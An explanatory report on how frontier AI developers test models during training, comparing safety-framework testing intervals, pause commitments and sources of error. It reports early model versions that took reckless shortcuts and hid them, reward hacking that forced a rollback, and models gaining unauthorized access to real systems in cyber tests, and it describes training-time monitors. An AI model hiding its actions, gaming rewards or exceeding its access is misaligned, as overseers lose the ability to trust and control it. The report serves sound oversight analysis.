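# Interim capability assessments during frontier AI training runs: promises, costs and pauses

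## What is an interim capability assessment, and why test a model before its training ends?

An interim capability assessment, or interim check, is a test that a developer runs before an AI model's training ends to see whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Developers of "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, usually test for these abilities before release, but testing for them during training is newer and harder.

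Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework, a policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. In it, the company promised to look for warning signs of dangerous ability while it trained its models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a looser promise to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what that phrase should oblige them to disclose. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, and that eight of them set conditions for halting development.

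### The stages of a training run

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The first and usually longest phase is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly.

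Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent. This phase includes reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the program strengthens whatever earned a high grade. Developers call a task, along with its tools and scoring rule, an RL environment. An RL environment for programming may let the model write and run code. A well-known weakness of RL is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Fortune (2026) gives cheating on an assessment as an example.

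Through both phases the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. If a run fails or goes wrong, it can resume from the last good copy. Testers can also run interim checks by loading a checkpoint on other machines while the main run continues. In its April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it took such "snapshots" at various points and based its final judgment partly on the trend across them.

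A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training needs some preparation before a test means much. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) compares three ways to post-train each of a series of these checkpoints: RL alone, supervised training on worked solutions alone, and supervised training followed by RL. Each post-trained checkpoint gives an estimate of what the model could do if pre-training stopped at that point.

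In practice, post-training, internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model) and release to outsiders overlap. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card appeared, and Anthropic changed the training at several points because of how the early versions behaved. So people may already be using a model by the time it is complete. A developer can run an interim check during pre-training, between pre-training and post-training, in the middle of RL, or just before the first employees get access.

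### Effective compute, thresholds, elicitation and the safety buffer

A developer that wants to test at regular intervals needs a way to measure a model's progress. Counting arithmetic operations is misleading because better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses effective compute instead. A pre-trained model has *K* times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with *K* times the training compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency multiply to a ninefold "effective scaleup".

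Effective compute describes pre-trained models and doesn't capture gains from later fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic had no metric for those gains in 2025, so it measured them by time and treated six months' worth as grounds for a new assessment, as it did a fourfold rise in effective compute. A model that gained most of its ability in RL could therefore improve a lot before either trigger applied.

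A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has one for cyberattacks, which a model meets if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra, released that September, as the first model to reach it. OpenAI has two grades of threshold. As METR quotes the framework, a model at the "High" level needs robust safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to deploy it. A developer can't apply the "Critical" rule if it waits until it has a release candidate to test for those abilities.

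Elicitation means using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training to bring out the most a model can do. For example, testers who want to know what a model understands about pathogens will use a version without safety training, since a refusal would hide the knowledge. Anthropic justified this in its 2025 policy by assuming that attackers may trick the model past its safeguards or steal its weights and retrain it.

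The fourth term, safety buffer, is the margin between the capability level at which a test triggers a warning and the level that would be dangerous. In the same policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, but its testers would stop ruling this out earlier, once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

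The buffer between the warning threshold and the dangerous level of capability matters more during training than at release because the model keeps learning after the test. Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, but the warning threshold is only a twofold increase below the dangerous level. The model can test just below the threshold and reach the dangerous level before the next test. The buffer has to be at least as wide as the interval between tests, plus a margin for improvements in elicitation during that time. Anthropic allowed for this in a footnote to its policy, which said that if a model came in barely below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could permit less than the usual fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were ready.

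### Loss, ability and behaviour

Engineers watch a training run constantly, but this is not safety testing. The number they watch most is the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions of the next fragment of text are from the actual text. The training program computes it automatically at every step. Engineers can see from a falling loss that the model is learning something, but not whether it has learned to write a working exploit.

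Loss and related measures can still justify further testing when they depart sharply from the pattern of earlier models. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how developers use perplexity (the loss in another mathematical form) and quick benchmark scores as "leading indicators". But the Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world ability.

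A capability assessment starts from that real-world question. Testers choose a threat, run structured tests related to it, and judge the results against a threshold. In more demanding assessments, they may ask novices to carry out a simulated sequence of steps from a weapons attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

Monitoring tracks what the model does as it trains. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff do not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to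 pause the activity.

Developers also run alignment evaluations, which put a model in staged situations to see what it is inclined to do. These resemble capability assessments, and a single round of testing often includes both, but a reassuring result about a model's inclinations doesn't show what it is able to do. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that acted most reliably as intended, but still rated the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models because the new model could do much more when it did go wrong.

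### Reasons to test early

The oldest argument for testing a model during training is that someone could steal its weights. Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished the risks of deploying a model from "containment risks", which come from merely possessing one. A thief can use the weights before the model is released, and an unfinished model may be nearly as useful as a finished one. The policy therefore counted a model as dangerous if it could become dangerous with additional post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training budget. This means that security during training has to match what the weights can do. OpenAI accepted this in practice, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and tighter access controls for Astra's checkpoints.

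Staff also use models long before the public does, and often give them wide access to the company's systems. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Some of those versions took reckless shortcuts and at times tried to hide what they had done.

An unfinished model can do damage outside the company too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later reported that a further search of transcripts had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because these incidents arose in testing, they show both that a model can cause harm before release and that dangerous-capability tests carry a risk of their own. RL raises similar worries,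 since it also gives models tools and rewards persistence.

Safeguards also take time to put in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security push that began in early April, involved roughly 150 product engineers, and reached its goals for most teams only by early summer. A developer that learns from its release test that it needed such a programme has already trained and stored the model without it. An interim result lets the developer start that work some months earlier.

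Interim assessments matter more because developers cannot perfectly forecast a model's abilities before training it. Belfield points out that this is true even when they know the compute and the data, and argues that companies should watch for surprises during the run. For example, signs of unusual strength during Mythos Preview's training led Anthropic to hold the model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review, which it had not done for any earlier model.

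### The case for waiting

The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before a model is fine-tuned, and that assessment during training raises technical problems that still need research. Side branches like those in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* are a partial solution, but each one takes extra work. A branch may also get less careful post-training than the final model will, in which case a poor score is weak evidence that the final model will lack the capability.

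Early tests can also give false reassurance. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use. The most worrying behaviour was discovered only during that use. Anthropic attributed this partly to the short review period and the difficulty of simulating the very long working sessions in which the behaviour arose. It still considered the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

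Perhaps the better objection to interim testing is that a release test would catch the same thing with a stronger model and better tools. This is right for some threats. Misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious problem only once a model is widely available, so the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can deal with it closer to release. It makes exceptions for abilities that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated adversaries, who might steal the weights, and for models that can act on their own or deceive their testers. In those cases a release test may find the ability, but only after the exposure has happened.

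A developer could instead apply its strictest safeguards from the first day of every run. That would remove much of the need for interim checks, but it would slow work on models that turn out to be harmless. The developer would also have to know in advance how strict the safeguards need to be.

### What counts as a pause

An interim assessment doesn't have to interrupt training, because testers work on a copy of the model. News reports tend to call any interruption or delay in a developer's work a pause. The distinctions below are based on what the developer interrupted or delayed, and why.

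| Term | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in order to test | Halts a run so that testers can examine the model before it learns more | A week's halt in RL while biologists test a checkpoint (hypothetical) |
| Stopping because of a test result | Halts a run because the model's measured ability has outgrown the safeguards | A rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy: pause pre-training if a model matches one whose required security is not yet in place |
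| Stopping after an incident | Halts a run because a model has caused harm or come close to it | OpenAI's two-week RL pause in summer 2026 |
| Rolling back | Discards recent training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint | Three days of Mythos Preview's RL, which Anthropic threw away in February 2026 over reward hacking |
| Postponing a run | Puts off the start of planned training | Larger RL runs for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI held back in August 2026 |
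| Delaying a release | Keeps a model from the public for longer, whether or not training goes on | OpenAI's delay of Astra over its cyber abilities |

Only the second of these shows an interim check governing a training run. A halt after an incident shows that a company can stop, but it is no evidence that the company's tests would have led it to stop in time. In the rollback, Anthropic acted on the model's behaviour, such as its notes to an imaginary reviewer, and not on a measurement of dangerous ability.

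Some cases fit more than one category in the table. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes both a delayed release and a "pause in its development". OpenAI's own descriptions also vary. In mid-August it called its largest RL run "planned" and on hold, which suggests a postponement, but two weeks later it wrote of having "restarted" a large run that it had previously paused. Other measures fit none of the categories. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview delayed internal use, and Anthropic's roughly month-long freeze in April 2026 applied to changes in its RL environments; the company did not describe it as a halt to training.

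## What have developers promised about testing during training?

The earliest promises to test during training included specific figures. Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each named a rise in effective compute after which they would test again, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a limit of three months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their figures in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its figures in February 2026. All three still promise to test, but mostly around a release or the start of internal use, and they largely choose when. Their promises to halt training after a bad result are also conditional, and Anthropic's have changed the most.

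### Anthropic's fixed intervals, 2023 to early 2026

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases during a training run. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

Anthropic also quantified its safety buffer. Its tests were to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. With a test at every fourfold increase, that left a further factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) to cover slow testing or improved elicitation.

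Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but extended the calendar limit from three months to six. Anthropic had just finished a round of tests three days late, and it said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In the policy's changelog, it said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations couldn't yet support such a precise figure. Testers would instead informally estimate how much a model's results would improve before the next round.

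In version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to "routinely test models", starting with a preliminary assessment. This established only whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing, by either the fourfold or the six-month measure. A model that met neither measure needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, ordered full testing.

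In a full assessment, testers had to:

- identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that a realistic attacker, with good prompting and some fine-tuning, could not get much more out of it;
- forecast how further training would change the results before the next round.

Anthropic wanted all this done, "ideally", within about a month of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then decide whether the model was far enough below every threshold. If the testers couldn't make that case, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even if no test proved it had.

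That burden of proof was demanding, but the timing requirements were looser than in 2023. The passage on intervals no longer mentioned mid-training tests. Anthropic outlined a plan in a footnote to track effective compute during pre-training, which would let the fourfold trigger apply mid-run, but it called the method an open research question. For cyberattacks, it promised only "either pre- or post-deployment testing", so it could have trained and released a model before running any specialized test of its hacking ability. The following year, OpenAI's Astra caused alarm over its cyber capabilities.

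### What Anthropic still promises to do during training

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and replaced the testing intervals with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses the dangers its models pose and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, of 8 July, as the latest.

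Version 3.4 contains no trigger based on effective compute and no fixed schedule for testing a model while it trains. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models. Each report must also cover any model in internal use that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. This always includes models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. The reports do not have to cover a checkpoint that exists only inside a training run.

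Anthropic has a faster rule for internal models. Once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of these two kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the first use of the model, so if staff began using a new version on 1 March and the company made its determination on 1 April, the analysis would be due by 1 May. Anthropic set no deadline for making that determination.

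The internal rule does not cover biological or chemical weapons. If a model became much better at helping to make them, Anthropic would have to publish an analysis when it released the model to the public, but not while it was training the model or using it in-house. This gap is surprising because Anthropic's original reason for testing early was that someone might steal an unreleased model.

Some looser duties do apply during training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The company also regularly briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role, on model training and capability tests. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and concerning behaviour.

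Anthropic must also either keep the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on a review before internal deployment and on monitoring during training and evaluations. The company could drop either practice, but it would normally have to disclose this in a later report.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, judged the new documents valuable for transparency but warned that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

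Anthropic's most recent promise is not part of the policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research into making future models more capable. This gives testers time with a finished model before it can speed up work on its successor, but it does not add any testing during the training run.

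### OpenAI's doubling rule and its replacement

OpenAI set the shortest testing interval of the three companies in its draft Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. It promised to run evaluations "before, during, and after training", and whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The second trigger mattered because a new training method can improve a model sharply before anyone has worked out how to express the gain as effective compute.

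OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in its revision of 15 April 2025. In the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to test frontier models "before we deploy our models and during development", but did not say how often. It also committed to measuring the most serious capabilities "during each covered deployment", which ties this testing to a model's use. Covered deployments include frontier models that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that it uses only internally.

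OpenAI said it adopted the new approach because advances in reasoning now let it produce better models more often and with less additional training. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, along with occasional "deeper dives" to check that those tests were still valid. Improvement with less additional training is also a reason to doubt a trigger based on compute. OpenAI could have replaced the doubling rule with a different fixed trigger, such as a test after a set number of RL steps, but did not.

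In August 2026 OpenAI began to add requirements for training itself. It had concluded from a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and from the early results on Astra that its framework was too narrow. OpenAI said it would require "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". It also made its new monitoring system mandatory for all RL runs and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, it required the system whenever the model uses tools.

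These rules concern how a model behaves and do not restore a schedule for measuring what it can do. A later proposal comes closer to a checkpoint in the everyday sense, a point that a run may not pass without permission. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI would like this documentation to grow into a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

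### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, fell between the other two in tone. The company said it was "aiming to" test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It called its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and designed "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach one before the next round of tests. This definition of the tests included a safety buffer, but Google DeepMind gave no figure for its size.

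In the second version, of February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced both numbers with an intention to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also intended to test models that showed an exceptional jump in ability and, "where appropriate", to assess before and during training how likely dangerous capabilities were. It kept the early-warning design and said it might test more often if progress sped up enough to make the buffer inadequate. Unlike the 2024 text, the 2025 version gives no numerical target against which a reader could check the number of tests in a given run.

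The third version, published in September 2025, extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that might greatly accelerate AI research. Earlier versions had concentrated on external release. As with Anthropic's newer rules, using a model is what triggers the requirement, and a company can train the model for months before that happens.

### How often each rule would trigger a test

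Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, and its effective compute rises steadily to ten times that of the last model the developer tested. The new model reaches the old model's effective compute after 10 days and twice that after 20 days.

| Rule | Developer and period | Tests during the run | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | OpenAI, from 2023 to 2025 | Days 20, 40 and 80 | 1.25-fold |
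| Every fourfold rise | Anthropic, from 2023 to 2026 | Day 40 | 2.5-fold |
| Every sixfold rise | Google DeepMind, from 2024 to 2025 | Day 60 | 1.7-fold |
| Every three months | Anthropic, from 2023 to 2024; Google DeepMind, from 2024 to 2025 | About day 90, if the clock starts with the run | 1.1-fold |

The fourfold rule does not trigger a second test because that would need sixteen times the old model's effective compute. The sixfold rule happens to trigger its test later in this run, which leaves less growth unchecked at the end. But if the run ended at five times the old model's effective compute, the sixfold rule would trigger no test, while the fourfold rule would trigger one on day 80. The deadline under Anthropic's later six-month limit could fall anywhere in the run or outside it, depending on the date of the previous round of testing.

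If a full assessment takes the month that Anthropic allowed in 2025, the results of the test on day 40 arrive on day 70. By then the model in training has seven times the old model's effective compute, up from four times when it was tested.

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer. If the old model scored just below the alarm level, the new one could become dangerous at six times the old model's effective compute, which it reaches on day 60. The fourfold rule starts a test on day 40, but a month-long assessment would end on day 70, ten days too late. Under the doubling rule, the first test starts on day 20 and ends on day 50, ten days before the model could become dangerous. The fourfold rule works here only if the testers finish within 20 days or the developer stops training while they work.

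In real runs, rules based on compute miss gains from reinforcement learning, and only rules based on calendar time would catch them. Under Anthropic's current policy, the same 100 days might include one Risk Report or none. The report would have to cover the new model only if staff were already using it and the company judged it significantly riskier than earlier models.

### Other developers

Five more companies that joined the Seoul commitments have published their own frameworks. The table summarizes what each company promised and gives the date of the version used.

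| Developer | When it tests | What follows if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Naver (June 2024) | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Holds back deployment until it has reduced the risk |
| Meta (February 2025) | Tracks performance throughout development and tests further when results call for it | Stops development at its "critical" level if it cannot reduce the risk |
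| Amazon (February 2025) | On an ongoing basis, including during training and before deployment | Does not deploy the model without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | During pre-training, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months | Pauses development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
| xAI (August 2025) | Measures models against benchmark limits for deployment | May temporarily shut down a system in an emergency |

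Microsoft's wording is the most useful of these for interim checks. It ties testing to stages that every run passes through, so the trigger doesn't depend on a contested measure of compute, and an auditor could establish whether a test took place at each stage. But Microsoft could satisfy "during pre-training" with a single test in the first week. Its early tests also look for general abilities, such as reasoning, that might indicate dangerous capabilities, and only a model that does well on them gets a deeper assessment.

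*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, including the frequency of evaluations. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The paper found that nearly all the companies failed to specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. Anthropic has since removed its fourfold rule, so at least one numerical interval in the graded frameworks no longer applies.

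### What a bad result obliges a developer to do

A testing schedule has little force unless the developer must act on a bad result. At Seoul the companies agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under that agreement, each company sets its own thresholds and decides when it has failed to keep risks below them.

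In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause further deployment or development, or introduce extra protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the alert level of an early-warning test before the right safeguards were ready. The second option meant that a training run could continue after a model reached the alert level. In 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

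OpenAI's 2023 draft had a simpler rule. The company would score each model's risk after accounting for safeguards, and a "critical" score would stop development until better safeguards brought it down to "high" or lower.

Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI can continue training after a mid-run result at the "High" level if it has suitable security controls. At the "Critical" level, it must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them would not be enough to resume development, even though the quoted wording requires nothing more, because the framework also requires safeguards during development at this level.

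OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement would be hard to apply in time. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a "lagging indicator". No test of a checkpoint could detect it, and a halt triggered by it would come months after the acceleration began.

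OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that level of cyber ability in Astra. It told Axios that it would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI said the measures were meant to let further development proceed safely. It thus treated "halt" as something it could apply to only some of the work on the model. A clause on marginal risk also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and remains more protective than the other developer.

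Anthropic's early promise was the most explicit. In 2023 it committed to pausing training whenever its ability to build larger models outran its ability to make them safe. By 2025 it had turned this into a sequence of steps. If testers could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would upgrade it to its ASL-3 safeguards, which include protecting the weights from theft by criminals and other non-state actors. If the upgrade would take time, the company could use an interim measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no such measure worked, it would delete the weights.

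A separate clause covered models still in pre-training. Anthropic would compare each one with the model that had prompted the stricter security requirement, and if the new one was at least as capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Training could resume before safeguards against misuse by customers were in place. Anthropic also promised to prepare its staff for such pauses and to run exercises simulating a model reaching a threshold during training.

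Version 3.0 ended that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. GovAI's researchers preferred this admission to a promise Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Two promises to delay remain in version 3.4, and both concern a model past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts a model as past it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment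 as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second promise, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match or exceed their overall risk reduction.

Neither promise covers a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. The promises also don't apply if an interim check finds that a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon but can't automate research. Anthropic says it will then maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but no rule requires it to stop training if they prove inadequate.

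In April 2026, after readers raised questions about the rewrite, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In the current text, the company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where neither promise applies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not name a test result that would lead the company to that conclusion.

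## How is a partly trained model tested, and how far can the result be trusted?

Testers take a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, usually give it brief post-training, and use its test results to predict what the finished model will be able to do. Most of the known errors in this procedure make the model look weaker than it is. A high score is therefore good reason to act, but a low score is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a finished model.

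### From trigger to decision

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that have not yet caught up with the leading models, calls for a full round of tests on the first model to exceed set benchmark scores for general ability or for dangerous subjects, then on any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. A large developer may have many runs going at once and first has to choose which ones to watch. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers set a compute threshold and test models trained with less only if they have a specialised purpose, such as modelling biological sequences. For bigger runs, researchers and safety staff together estimate how large a jump in capability to expect, given the planned compute, any new algorithms and whether the company intends a major launch.

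Once a run reaches a trigger, an engineer copies a checkpoint to separate machines. The copy needs the same protection from theft as the original.

A checkpoint from pre-training tends to continue a test question instead of answering it. Testers therefore give a copy of the checkpoint brief post-training, with examples of following instructions and using tools. For dangerous subjects, they leave out the training that teaches a model to refuse, which produces what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" version. Supervised training alone may weaken the abilities that the test is meant to measure. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, supervised training on worked solutions lowered the checkpoints' scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while RL left those scores essentially unchanged.

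Automated tests come first because testers can finish them within days. The Frontier Model Forum lists question sets on practical biology research and weapons-related knowledge, and programming tasks drawn from real software projects. Testers may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern. If the new model does consistently worse than one already judged safe, testers can stop there.

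A score near the alarm level calls for slower tests with human experts. Many of these tests cover "bottlenecks", skills an attacker could not succeed without, such as carrying out a laboratory procedure correctly. The Forum says this stage takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work on a novel chemical agent with the model's help and three others work with only the internet. Outside experts then graded the results. In a separate trial, five teams tried to construct a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team consisted of a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled user of language models.

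The last step is deciding what the results mean. At Anthropic, the subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. METR's template is stricter. The testers' report must state which tasks the model cannot do and how much further training would be safe, and both an internal committee and an outside organisation must review it. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

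Developers often publish decisions without clearly stating the rule behind them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He called such judgements "a function of vibes", although he thought most of them turned out well. Without a number fixed in advance, a developer under pressure to continue can find a reason to accept a somewhat higher score.

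### Testing a copy while training continues

Testers work on a copy of the model, so the main cluster, the large group of linked processors used for training, can keep updating the original's weights. But the results describe a version that is out of date by the time they arrive.

Training has to wait if the developer's rules require approval before it continues. Under METR's template, the developer writes a "pre-scaleup safety case", an argument that the next stretch of training will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. If the run reaches the end of the approved stretch before the next approval comes, it must stop. Even without such a rule, a developer would have reason to stop if early results showed the model so close to the threshold that it might cross it before the tests end.

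Testing a copy also doesn't help when the training itself is dangerous. An RL environment that lets a model attack software or reach outside systems can cause harm during the run, regardless of what tests of an earlier checkpoint found. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks in 2026 for this kind of reason. Finally, the brief post-training and the tests need their own processors, and a developer with none to spare has to take them from the main run.

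### Errors that make a model look weaker

**Weak elicitation.** Testers may fail to bring out what a model can do. Even the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though Anthropic believed this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people who knew more science, so a trial with novices would have understated how much it could help an expert. METR's template calls for testers to try as hard as an attacker with the weights would, including by fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks and having several copies work together. Testers cannot be sure they have tried everything, and better tools may appear after the test.

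The learning rate sets how far the training program shifts the weights after each batch. Engineers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which lets the weights settle and improves the model's scores. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had this benefit because its learning rate is still high. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 billion and 40 billion tokens (fragments of text) into a 160-billion-token run with models that had complete runs of those lengths, with the learning rate lowered as usual. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and on mathematical reasoning, although they had seen just as much text. Testers can reduce this error by training the checkpoint a little further with a falling learning rate before they test it.

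A model's score before post-training is a poor guide to how much post-training will improve it. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned different base models on increasing amounts of the same material and tracked their scores. For most models, each tenfold increase in data added roughly the same number of points, but that number varied from model to model. Suppose model A starts at 30 points and gains 5 with every tenfold increase, while model B starts at 25 and gains 10. After two tenfold increases, B leads by 45 to 40. A tester who measured both only at the start would have wrongly judged A the more dangerous. This comparison was between different models, but the paper also found that the scores of checkpoints from a single run, measured before post-training, did not fully capture how much each could gain from it.

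An accurate test can still mislead if the model improves sharply before the next one. This is especially likely with long tasks. If an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 11% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. Scoring each step lets testers anticipate a jump that would seem sudden if they counted only completed attacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore partial credit for this reason.

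The measured gap between two Anthropic models depended heavily on the test used. Data Science Dojo, citing the system card, reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of recreating known security flaws, the two scored 83.8% and 78.1%, so someone who watched only that test would have seen a small improvement. These were finished models, not checkpoints of one run, so the figures don't show how fast the ability grew in training. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limits of its assessment.

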